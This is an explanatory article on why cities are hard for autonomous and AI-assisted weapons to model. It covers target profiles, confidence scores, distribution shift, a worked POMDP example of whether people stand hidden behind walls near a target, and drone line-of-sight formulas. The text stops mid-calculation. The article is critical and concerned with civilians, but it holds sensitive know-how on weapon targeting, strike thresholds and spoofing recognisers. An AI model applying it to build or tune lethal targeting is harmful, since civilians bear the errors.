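# Why cities are hard for autonomous and AI weapons to model: partial observability and out-of-distribution inputs

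## Autonomous weapons and how they represent their surroundings

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It compares sensor data with a general description of its intended targets, and a match triggers the strike. A land mine is a crude example, since enough weight on its fuse sets it off. A more recent example is a drone that uses a camera and a small computer to search an area for vehicles or fuel tanks. Armed forces have mostly kept such weapons, apart from mines, to places without civilians. Their spread towards inhabited places raises the question, for engineering as well as law, of how well software can represent a city, where buildings block the view, soldiers and civilians share the streets, and the scene can change within minutes.

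### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person has switched it on, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". This definition appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. To engage a target means to apply force to it. The weapon strikes based on sensor readings and a target profile, which is a generalised description such as the shape, speed, or heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

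This wording does not require artificial intelligence. It covers mines, the close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack. The United States uses almost the same words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Britain once used a much narrower definition. In 2017 it required a machine that could understand higher-level intent and choose its own course of action, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object to demanding thresholds such as "full autonomy" because they leave out most of the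 systems already in service. In September 2026 states agreed on basic elements of a shared definition, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), but they had not released the text when Hindustan Times published *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* in October.

Two related technologies fall outside the ICRC's definition. One is last-stage guidance, in which a person picks the target and software flies the final approach. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a Ukrainian example, the VGI-9, in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The pilot steers a small drone to the area by video link, confirms the target by eye and switches on the lock. The drone then holds its course to the chosen point even if jamming cuts the radio link. UNIAN's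 *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes the same division of labour between person and software in 2026.

Decision-support software sifts information for people who then decide. Ukraine's defence ministry runs a system that ranks live drone videos by how much fighting or movement they show, while human operators do most of the classifying and logging. The term AI-assisted weapon covers any weapon or targeting process in which software recognises or proposes targets but a person chooses what to strike.

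The technical task also depends on who chooses the target. After a person has identified an object and the weapon has locked on, the software only has to track that object. A drone that searches an area has to decide whether each object it passes belongs to a target category. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and software-executed modes during a mission. AI-assisted weapons share much of the modelling problem with autonomous weapons because both can use the same software to label objects, but with AI-assisted weapons a person has a chance to catch a wrong label before the strike.

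### From sensor to strike

Boulanin and Verbruggen divide autonomy into sensing, deciding and acting. For a weapon that targets vehicles, five steps are more useful. Suppose a drone flies over a district looking for military trucks.

An autonomous weapon's representation of its surroundings begins with a sensor. Some weapons use a video camera, which turns light into 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels. Others measure heat, sound, radar echoes or weight. This step uses hardware and involves no learning, but anything the sensor fails to register is missing from every later step.

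A perception model then turns the raw readings into labelled objects with positions, for example "truck, lower left of the frame". Older software compares the readings with patterns that engineers have stored in memory. In newer weapons the perception model is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted using labelled examples. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, carries a learned model. Its makers trained it on openly available data to identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, tanks and a few other classes, and CSIS gives its detection range as 1 km. A cement mixer has no label of its own on such a list, so the software either ignores it or gives it the label that fits best.

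The drone also needs an estimate of where it is and what lies around it, which engineers produce by combining several kinds of knowledge. Satellite navigation supplies the position when it works. To cope with jamming, some Ukrainian long-range drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints by comparing the camera's view with a stored map, made up of satellite and terrain images that their operators loaded before take-off. A learned model may recognise the landmarks, and written rules of geometry convert a spot in the picture into a spot on the ground. The stored map can be out of date, because it shows the ground as it was when the images were taken.

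The weapon then compares what it has detected with its target profile. A land mine's profile is a written rule. In Boulanin and Verbruggen's version, the mine detonates if the weight is between X and Y kilograms. The profile of the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition of the late 1980s, is the signal of an enemy radar. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count the Harpy among the older weapons whose simple tracking functions behave predictably. The rule for the truck-hunting drone might be to strike if the label is "military truck", the confidence score exceeds 0.9 and the position is inside the assigned area. Engineers wrote that rule and anyone can read it. But part of the target profile is learned, because nobody wrote the meaning of "military truck", which exists only as numbers inside the network.

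Finally, control software steers the drone into the object or releases a munition. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian manufacturer, uses one algorithm to follow the target, a second to fly the drone, and a separate neural network to keep redrawing the target's outline. By this stage an early mistake is hard to undo. The matching rule uses only the label assigned to the truck, so even a flawless rule produces a wrong strike if the label is wrong.

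### Training, testing and confidence

Engineers who want software to learn to tell military trucks from civilian ones might collect 10,000 photographs and label each by hand. They would use 8,000 of them, the training set, to adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels. They would keep the other 2,000, the test set, out of training so that the network cannot score well merely by having stored the pictures. If it labels 1,900 of those correctly, its test accuracy is 95 per cent. This figure estimates the network's accuracy only on photographs similar to those in the test set.

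CSIS reports that the Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry that builds recognition software, hold back a "validation dataset" of images that has no overlap with the training data. For a given Russian tank, it includes images of the tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. Such a set can contain only the variations that somebody thought of and managed to collect. Training data can also become outdated. The team's first models, trained in 2022 on footage from fixed cameras along main roads, became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and their vehicles stopped moving freely along roads. The drone footage that replaced the road cameras brought new angles, resolutions and object sizes.

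With each label, a recogniser usually gives a confidence score. In a common design the network computes a raw score *z* for every label and converts the raw scores into fractions that add up to 1:

*p*(label *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax converts raw scores of 3.0 for "military" and 0.4 for "civilian" into 0.93 and 0.07. It gives the same result for −1.0 and −3.6, because only the difference between the two scores matters. A photograph that fits both classes poorly can therefore receive the same 93 per cent for "military" as one that fits that class well. Even if the training set contained no buses, a bus still gets two scores that add up to 1.

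Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2015 experiment in which researchers deliberately produced images that were meaningless to people but that vision software labelled as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence. The software is now old, and the experiment does not show how often such errors occur with a camera above a street. Raising the confidence threshold for a strike from 0.9 to 0.99 prevents some wrong strikes and causes more missed targets, but it does not stop errors that score above 0.99.

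### Where armed forces have used them

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. In most cases civilians are absent from the area, or the user keeps them out with barriers. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and operators watch almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the major exception, and the harm they did to civilians led to treaties specifically on mines.

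The usual targets of autonomous weapons are easy to describe to a machine. An incoming missile crosses a nearly empty sky, faster than almost anything civilian, and a radar can be detected by its emissions. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect the sonar signature, shape and course of a certain military submarine, but a weapon designed to detect utility trucks carrying soldiers may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. This could happen even if the sensor worked perfectly, because the civilian trucks would also fit the target profile.

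A weapon's surroundings matter as much as its target. Boulanin and Verbruggen, writing about navigation, note that air and water contain few obstacles and obey well-understood physics. A city centre can produce more combinations of events than a programmer could write into a model. They judge an environment by whether sensors can observe all of it, whether it is orderly, whether it stays still and whether an opponent is trying to defeat the system. The open sea is favourable on most of these criteria, but hardly on the last. They also found that target recognition worsened rapidly as scenes became more cluttered. That finding describes the recognition systems of 2017, when machine learning in weapons was still experimental, and it needs to be tested again before anyone applies it to today's networks.

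Use is now spreading beyond these settings. Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since January, with a person still making the decision. A Russian drone that hit the city of Zaporizhzhia in July had picked its own target, according to an investigation relayed by the Hindustan Times. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

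### The argument about cities

The case that cities make these weapons less dependable has six premises:

1. Cities are cluttered and changeable.
2. Sensors register only part of what is there, because walls, roofs and vehicles block the view.
3. Inputs from a city are more likely to be unlike the training examples, a difference that researchers call distribution shift.
4. Perception models make more errors on such inputs.
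5. Users cannot rely on the system to notice that an input is unfamiliar and hold back.
6. Good test results from other places therefore do not carry over to a city.

CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that densely built areas in eastern Ukraine often confuse advanced sensors and algorithms. They confuse well-trained human operators too, so it is fair to compare the systems with people who also make mistakes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe "brittleness", a rapid loss of performance outside the training data, sometimes after changes that a person would think irrelevant. They add that such failures can be hard to detect. Their military examples, such as a recogniser trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, are scenarios, not measurements from combat.

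Each premise can be doubted separately. Urban areas differ in how cluttered they are and how quickly they change, and an evacuated suburb may change less in a week than a market street does in an hour. Several drones viewing an area from different sides see more of it than one drone does. Developers can also make city scenes familiar to a model by adding them to its training set. The makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, need about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone, although a week may be too long where a street looks different after each night's shelling. How many more errors a model makes on unfamiliar inputs has to be measured, and the number could vary a good deal between models.

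The uncertainty with the largest practical consequences is whether a weapon can reliably recognize unfamiliar inputs. If it could, and then declined to strike, clutter and novelty would mostly lead to missed targets, and far fewer bystanders would be harmed. The argument about test results can also be challenged, because armed forces could run their tests in cities. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that if engineers keep tuning a weapon against one test location, it can perform worse in other places, even ones its training data covered.

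Better training data would not solve the problem of partial observability. Even if a recogniser had been trained on examples of everything in a city, it still could not label a family hidden behind a wall.

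## What makes a city unstructured and changeable

Engineers call a setting structured when it contains few kinds of object, those objects follow known rules, and somebody controls the layout. A programmer can then write down in advance most of what a machine will encounter. An unstructured setting lacks these features. A street market can be unstructured even when every trader understands its customs, because nobody has put those customs into a form that software can use.

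A setting is dynamic if it can change while a machine is still working out what to do. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021), an article on the law of armed conflict, takes this definition from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A drone that needs half a second to process each frame will aim about 7 metres behind a car travelling at 50 km/h unless it also predicts the car's path. For weapons, the definition also has to include changes between observations. For example, a bridge on a drone's stored map may have collapsed last week.

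Kwik and Van Engers, like Boulanin and Verbruggen, treat air and sea as simpler than land, which has irregular ground, vegetation, unstable surfaces, and many more people and machines to take into account. The comparison below adds a warehouse and is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Setting | Structure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | High: standard shelves, marked aisles, one operator who sets the rules | Constant, but the operator's computers record most of it |
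| Open sea | Fairly high: few kinds of object, though nobody controls the layout | Ships and waves move, but there is little to map |
| Farmland | Moderate: few buildings, irregular ground and plants | Slow from day to day, large from season to season |
| City | Low, with orderly districts | At every speed from seconds to years |

How structured a place is doesn't determine how much it changes. A busy automated warehouse is structured but keeps changing, while an abandoned district full of rubble is unstructured but may look the same for weeks. An inhabited city under attack is usually both unstructured and changeable.

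### Layers, density and mixture

The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps' *Urban Operations* (2022), a manual for commanders and their staffs, attributes the complexity of city fighting to the density of manmade terrain, people, and the infrastructure that keeps them supplied. Streets and ground floors form the surface level, with roofs and upper storeys above it and basements, sewers and metro tunnels below. One point on a flat map may therefore hold a railway platform, a shop, six floors of flats and a roof. Two coordinates are enough to locate a truck in a field, but they don't show which of these levels a person is on. The manual also separates the space outside buildings from the space inside them, where activity goes on unseen.

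A short flight over a city can cross high-rise offices, warehouses, a strip of shops and a suburb of similar houses. Streets may form a grid, radiate from a centre or follow no regular pattern. In some old quarters of Middle Eastern cities, they are too narrow for many military vehicles because they were built for pedestrians and animals. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) says in *The Changing Character of Warfare* (2020) that a city has more possible firing positions and routes than a map shows.

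Civilians and fighters share this space, and TRADOC lists the difficulty of telling them apart among the main problems. In the foreword, Lieutenant General Theodore Martin observes that if opponents of every kind, including criminals, make up only 1 per cent of a city of 2 million, they still number 20,000. A "hostile" label is less reliable when so few people are hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that software sorts people into hostile and harmless and gets 95 per cent of each group right. It flags 19,000 of the hostile people, but also 5 per cent of the other 1.98 million, or 99,000, so only about 16 per cent of those it flags are hostile. If half the population were hostile, about 95 per cent of those flagged would be. The same problem arises in identifying a few military trucks among thousands of delivery vans.

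Both documents are guidance for soldiers, based on past battles and expert judgement, and neither measures how well software performs. Some of the conditions they describe affect drones less than infantry. Kwik and Van Engers point out that flying above a dense city need not be harder than flying anywhere else, and that the difficulty is interpreting what is on the ground. Stacked floors hardly affect a weapon that only looks for tanks in the street, although the traffic around the tanks does.

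### Seconds, days and months

Streets change from second to second as people and vehicles move, and districts fill and empty over the working day. TRADOC likens intelligence analysis in cities to weather forecasting because construction, traffic and the movement of people can alter the terrain so quickly. Software can learn regular changes, such as the weekday rush hour, but rarer events are harder to learn. American soldiers on tours of a year or less saw Ramadan once at most, and many commanders in Iraq needed several deployments before they adapted to it. Training footage gathered over a few months would also include Ramadan once at most.

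A building's use can change within days while its structure stays the same. Most schools in the Gaza Strip had become shelters for people fleeing bombardment before the strikes that damaged them, according to L'Orient Today's *97% of Gaza schools damaged or destroyed, according to UN* (2025). A map would still show the structure of such a school correctly, but a planner who assumed it was empty at night would be badly wrong. The opposite error is to treat a building as an ordinary shop after fighters have started storing ammunition in it. People also move, so population figures for a district could be useless within a week. The United Nations (2026) estimates that the war displaced more than 1.9 million people within Gaza, many of them several times.

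War changes a city's buildings over months. In early January 2024, three months into the war in Gaza, 69,147 structures were affected, or about 30 per cent of the total, according to Dawn's *Satellite images show 30pc of Gaza destroyed, UN centre says*. Arab News reported that the count had reached 151,265, or 63 per cent, by July 2024. UNOSAT (2025), the United Nations Satellite Centre, identified 192,812 affected structures, or about 78 per cent, in images from 8 July 2025. The two later counts include buildings with only possible damage. Without those buildings, the share was roughly half in July 2024 and 65 per cent in July 2025, which is still more than double the January 2024 figure.

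The speed of destruction matters more to a stored map than the total. The centre's analysts compared images from 26 November 2023 with others taken about six weeks later and found 22,174 newly damaged structures in the areas of Gaza City and Khan Younis alone, or more than 500 a day. The UN Environment Programme estimates that nearly two thirds of Gaza's 61 million tonnes of debris came from the first five months of the war, according to Middle East Eye's *Gaza buried under 61m tonnes of rubble*. A pre-war map would have gone out of date fastest in those months.

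Gaza kept changing after the ceasefire of October 2025. By August 2026 the number of destroyed structures had risen by 9 per cent, according to UN News' *Gaza* (2026), and in one week aid agencies put up or handed out nearly 500 new tents. The share of structures with any damage rose only from 81 per cent in October 2025 to 82 per cent in June 2026. Those figures come from OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 8 July 2026* (2026) and *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 2 September 2026* (2026), two bulletins from the UN's humanitarian office. Most of the buildings destroyed after the ceasefire were presumably already damaged, so a map that marked buildings only as damaged or intact would not have shown the change.

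Few cities at war lose as much as Gaza has, and the figures measure damage, not navigation errors. A drone that navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored images might still recognise a district where many roofs have holes, especially if the street lines remain visible. An old map also doesn't directly cause wrong labels, because a perception model can label each new frame without a map. Changes to a city most affect the parts of a weapon that depend on stored facts, such as its route, the limits of its assigned area, and any list of schools and hospitals to avoid.

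### An old record in a slowly changing place

Stored data about a place can be years out of date even if little has changed there recently. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The target records still described the site as a naval facility. People, not an autonomous weapon, chose the target.

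In 2013 the school and the neighbouring military base formed one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A football pitch and brightly painted walls were visible by 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026). An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a software tool that was not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database entry. Some staff expected Maven, a system that gathers intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting, to catch outdated information. It did not, though there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and most of these details come from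 unnamed officials.

The school in Minab had been recognisable in satellite pictures for years, but the correction was in the wrong system, so more frequent pictures would not have prevented the strike. An autonomous weapon that relied on the same database would have started from the same mistake. How out of date stored records become therefore depends on how well an organisation passes on what its staff already know, as well as on how quickly the city changes.

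### Changes made by an opponent

In war, some people also change the scene deliberately to defeat the weapon. They can hide a real target or make something harmless look like one. TRADOC mentions tarps and corrugated metal that block the view into alleys from above, and it warns that an adversary can use workday crowds as cover. Kwik and Van Engers describe a modern battlefield as a place where a machine deals with allies, civilians and enemies at once, and only the enemies are trying to make it fail.

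Changes an opponent makes deliberately are worse than ordinary clutter. Traffic and weather may expose a flaw in a recogniser once in ten thousand frames, but an opponent who discovers the flaw can trigger it repeatedly. Designers can make the weapon harder to trick by adding some randomness to its behaviour, but Kwik and Van Engers note that this also makes it harder for its own users to predict. Concealment also does not reliably indicate a fighter, because residents hang tarps for shade, and these may look no different from above.

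### Whether such settings lead to opaque software

Kwik and Van Engers argue that complex, unstructured settings push designers towards software that people cannot readily explain. To write a program by hand, someone must first reduce the task to rules. Following Russell and Norvig, they say this fails when programmers cannot foresee every situation or every change, or cannot explain how they themselves perform the task. Designers then turn to machine learning, and the result is often opaque, meaning that an observer can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other.

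The argument is convincing for object recognition, because a category such as "military truck" is hard to put into rules. But the city cannot be the only reason designers choose learned models. Ukraine's Avengers team trained its first models on footage of main roads, which are far more orderly than a city centre. Picking out a vehicle in a camera image seems to be hard enough on its own to lead designers to that choice.

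The argument is weaker for the weapon as a whole. Kwik and Van Engers themselves expect designers to combine learned models with symbolic ones, which follow explicit rules. The truck-hunting drone in the earlier example combines a learned label with a written strike rule. After a wrong strike, investigators could establish that the label "military truck" had triggered it, even if they could not explain why the network produced that label.

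Armed forces can also deploy an autonomous system somewhere easier to model instead of building a more complex model. Israel's Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, operated autonomously only along the border with Gaza, an area that Kwik and Van Engers describe as well mapped and relatively static. This approach excludes cities, and it works only while the border stays quiet.

Opacity also causes problems for the armed forces, which gives designers a reason to avoid it. If one of several hundred identical drones makes a serious mistake, the army needs to know quickly whether the rest share the fault. Engineers can also check software for hidden faults before anyone uses the weapon if they can inspect how it works, and operators may refuse to rely on a system whose decisions they cannot understand. Kwik and Van Engers set out these reasons at length, but their article is a legal analysis of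 other people's writing. It does not survey designers or compare weapons built for simple and complex places, so it supports only a claim about a tendency. Designers often accept an opaque model because it performs better, but it is hard to judge in advance how that model will behave on a street where nobody has tested it.

### Street grids, cameras and digital maps

One could object that cities are among the most orderly places people have made. Many streets follow a grid, suburbs repeat the same house, and traffic keeps to lanes and obeys signs. Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge that commercial driving software benefits from this order. Cities are also rich in data. Anna Gielas, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, reports estimates of 230,000 to 250,000 surveillance cameras in Moscow and 11.2 million in Beijing, roughly one for every two inhabitants. She argues that software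 combining cameras, motion sensors and radio traffic could pick out an unfamiliar group of people moving through a district. On this view, a city may be easier to model than a forest, which has no installed sensors.

The objection is strongest for a force that defends its own city while the power is still on. It holds the building plans and controls the cameras, and residents can tell it what has changed. Ukraine's network of microphones for detecting aircraft shows that a country at war can keep a large set of sensors running. Even so, Gielas describes blind spots where new smart lampposts stand beside decades-old traffic lights on isolated controllers. She also writes mostly about what such systems could do, and doesn't measure how often they raise false alarms.

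An attacker starts with much less. Gielas writes that these networks benefit "the controlling force", and an attacking army would have to capture them or break into them. Fighting then disables many of them for both sides, and even an intact camera contributes nothing without electricity or a network connection. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps warn that operations in a city can cause uncontrollable fires, power cuts and floods from failed pumps, and TRADOC expects communications to be interrupted often. In Gaza the war destroyed 90 per cent of the energy infrastructure, according to OCHA's September bulletin. It also destroyed 81 per cent of the information and communication assets and damaged the other 19 per cent, according to OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 10 June 2026* (2026).

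A city's street layout survives disruption better than its traffic rules do. The street grid is still visible from the air after a power cut, although the war in Gaza destroyed 74 per cent of the road network and damaged another 13 per cent. Traffic rules work only while drivers follow them, and a family escaping shellfire may well drive on the wrong side of the road. Software that treats unusual driving as suspicious would then be most likely to err when civilians are in most danger.

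A weapon that carries its own copy of a digital map can still use it during a power cut, but the copy goes out of date. Satellite and aerial images are the most dependable way to update it, because they need neither electricity in the city nor permission from whoever controls it. The images that UNOSAT compared during the war in Gaza were between about three weeks and three months apart. An army with its own satellites and drones can photograph a district far more often and can probably keep its map of roofs and roads fairly current, but it can't update its map of the rooms under those roofs this way.

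## Partial observability and what sensors miss in a city

From above, a roof looks the same whether the rooms under it are empty or full of people. This is an example of partial observability, where sensor readings do not determine the state. The state is all the facts about the surroundings that bear on a decision, whether or not a sensor detects them. Partial observability differs from a labelling error because a system can label everything in the frame correctly while the people who matter most are out of sight.

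Forests, fog and the surface of the sea also hide things, but a city hides more people, and hides them close to fighters and their vehicles.

### States, observations and beliefs

Researchers model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the idea from operations research into artificial intelligence. Its opening example is a robot in an office building with similar corridors. The robot's observations may place it almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with no way to tell which. Averaging the two would put it between the fifth and sixth floors, where it almost certainly isn't.

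For a weapon, imagine that a drone has found a military truck parked beside a block of flats, and the open question is whether people are near the truck. The POMDP has six parts:

- *S*, the possible states. Here there are two, "people near" and "nobody near".
- *A*, the actions: strike, look again or leave.
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the transition probabilities. Each is the chance that the state becomes *s*′ if it is now *s* and the system takes action *a*. People may walk up to the truck while the drone circles.
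- Ω, the possible observations: "people seen" and "nothing seen".
- *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*), the observation probabilities. Each is the chance of getting the reading *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′. Walls enter the model here, because they lower the chance that people who are present show up in the reading.
- *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward, a number for how good or bad it is to take action *a* in state *s*. For illustration, let a strike with nobody near score +1, a strike with people near −20, and leaving 0.

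"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how things got there.

The system has no direct access to *s*, so it keeps a belief *b*, which assigns a probability *b*(*s*) to every state. After each action and reading it computes a new belief *b*′:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum on the right is a prediction. The system multiplies the old belief in each possible previous state *s* by the chance of moving from *s* to *s*′, then adds up the results. It then multiplies the prediction by *O*, the probability of getting the reading *o* if *s*′ were true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The products need not add up to 1, so the system divides each by their total, which is the overall probability of getting the reading *o*.

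Memory can partly make up for poor sensing. Kaelbling and colleagues put an agent on a row of four squares. It can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. The agent starts with an equal chance of being on any of those three. Each time it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. After two tries without seeing the goal, its belief that it is on the easternmost square has risen from 33 to 74 per cent, although its observations cannot distinguish that square from the first or second.

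A system that reacts only to its latest reading discards this information and acts the same way in every place that looks the same. The truck-hunting drone's written rule, which tests a label, a confidence score and a position, has this flaw. Storing only the most probable state is also risky. If the chance of people near the truck is 21 per cent, the most probable state is "nobody near", and a system that stores only that state loses the 21 per cent figure that should stop it from attacking.

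### How much "nothing seen" is worth

Suppose people are near 30 per cent of such trucks, and the sensor raises a false alarm at 5 per cent of the trucks with nobody nearby. On open ground, it detects people near a truck 95 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 trucks, 300 have people nearby, and the sensor misses them at 15. The other 700 have nobody nearby, and the sensor correctly detects nothing at 665. That makes 680 blank readings, 15 of them at trucks with people nearby, so a blank reading cuts the chance that people are there from 30 per cent to 2.2 per cent.

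If the trucks are beside buildings whose walls reduce the sensor's chance of showing people from 95 to 40 per cent, it misses the people at 180 trucks instead of 15. The result is "nothing seen" 845 times, and people are present in 21 per cent of those cases. The rates are invented, but in general a blank reading is weaker evidence that nobody is there when the sensor is less likely to show people who are. If its chance of showing them fell to 5 per cent, the same as its false-alarm rate, a blank reading would leave the chance that people are present at 30 per cent.

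With the rewards above, a strike has a positive expected score only if the chance that people are present is below 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. A system with the right observation probabilities would therefore strike on open ground and hold fire beside the flats. When a system correctly allows for partial observability, the main effect is that it holds fire on some real targets.

The danger to bystanders comes from getting those probabilities wrong. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a belief matches the true probabilities because the system computes it from a correct model of the observations and transitions. If engineers measured the 95 per cent on open ground and nobody changed it for the city, the software would compute 2.2 per cent and strike. Over 845 blank readings, it would predict people at about 19 trucks when there were actually people at 180. A weapon that follows a fixed rule instead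 of computing a belief has the same problem, but it is harder to see, because whoever wrote the rule had to assume what a blank reading means.

The acceptable level of doubt also depends on the weapon's effects. *Full-Auto Teddy Bear* (McLain, 2018), an opinion article on robots in city fighting, argues that forces could accept less certainty if those effects were non-lethal and reversible. In the example, changing the score for harming bystanders from −20 to −1 to reflect the lesser harm would raise the acceptable level of doubt from 4.8 to 50 per cent, even though the people behind the wall would be no easier to detect.

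### Why a second look from the same place adds little

If each reading were independent, a second blank one would lower the risk from 21 to 15 per cent, and a fifth would lower it to about 4 per cent, just under the limit for a strike.

However, repeated looks from the same angle are blocked by the same walls. Suppose the 40 per cent arises because 39 per cent of the people stand in the open, where the sensor shows them 95 per cent of the time, and 61 per cent are behind walls, where the reading is the same as for an empty scene. A second blank reading then lowers the risk only from 21.3 to 20.8 per cent, and a hundred more barely change it. The first look would already have shown nearly everyone in the open, and further frames contain no information about the people behind walls.

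This matters for software that treats video frames as separate pieces of evidence. At 30 frames a second, a hovering drone would collect five blank readings in a sixth of a second. If a program combined them as if they were independent, its estimate would fall below the strike limit almost at once, even though the frames after the first added almost no information.

Looking from another side helps more. If the spots hidden from each drone were unrelated, a blank reading from the second drone would lower the risk to about 15 per cent. That figure is optimistic, because a windowless inner room is hidden from every drone outside. McLain suggests sending reconnaissance robots into a building to locate people before an assault team enters. This would get sensors past the walls, but it takes time and reveals the attackers' presence.

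Waiting can also help, since people who are indoors now may come out later. But a reading that showed no one becomes less reliable as it ages. If there is a 2 per cent chance each minute that someone walks up to the truck, a 2.2 per cent risk that someone is there grows to about 12 per cent five minutes after the last look. A drone that checked the street, flew behind a tower and came back to strike would need to account for this through the transition probabilities in its belief update.

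### The difficulty of planning where to look

A better-designed system would choose its next viewpoint as part of its plan. A POMDP treats gathering information like any other action. Circling behind the flats uses battery and time but makes the system's belief more certain, so the best plan balances the two.

Finding that plan is very hard in the worst case. When the system always knows the state, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the state is only partially observed. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis consider it even less likely to have a fast general solution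 than NP-complete problems, for which nobody has found one.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length, because a plan has to specify an action after every possible series of readings. With three actions and two readings, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most of these are not the best choice under any belief. The algorithm that Kaelbling and colleagues propose saves work by leaving many of them out, but its running time can still become extremely long on some problems.

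The number of states also grows quickly. Twenty buildings that are each either occupied or empty have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the methods in the 1998 paper need a list of every one, which the paper describes as a weakness. Twenty separate probabilities would be enough if each building's occupancy were independent of the others, but in a bombardment people who flee one building go into the next.

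*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the planning problem, a fast method that guarantees even a near-optimal plan either doesn't exist or is unlikely to. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* finds that restricting the search to small policies moves the problem into a lower complexity class, but computer scientists still regard that class as intractable.

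These hardness results are all theorems about worst cases, and an ordinary street may be far easier. They have little bearing on the truck example, which has two states and needs only a line of arithmetic, so a faster computer would give the same 21 per cent. They matter for a drone that has to search a district full of buildings on one battery. Its designers will have to use approximations, and can seldom prove how good those are.

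### How much of a street is visible from the air

Public estimates of how often buildings block the view from a drone come mainly from radio engineering. Al-Hourani and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal LAP Altitude for Maximum Coverage*, wanted to know how high to fly a small radio station that would restore communications after a disaster. They gave a formula for the chance *P* that a straight line between the aircraft and a receiver on the ground is free of buildings:

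*P* = 1 / (1 + *a* · exp(−*b*(θ − *a*)))

The angle θ is the aircraft's height above the horizon in degrees, seen from the ground, so 90° is directly overhead. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the type of area. A larger *a* means the aircraft has to be higher in the sky before the line is likely to be clear, and *b* sets how steeply the chance rises with the angle. Engineers fitted both constants to artificial cities built to the specifications of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The specifications describe an area by the share of ground covered by buildings, the number of buildings per square kilometre and a scale for their heights.

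*Efficient 3-D Placement of an Aerial Base Station* (2016) gives the commonly quoted constants for an urban area, *a* = 9.61 and *b* = 0.16. At 45°, θ − *a* is 35.39, and multiplying by 0.16 gives 5.66. The exponential of −5.66 is about 0.0035. Multiplying that by 9.61 gives 0.033, so *P* is 1/1.033, or 97 per cent.

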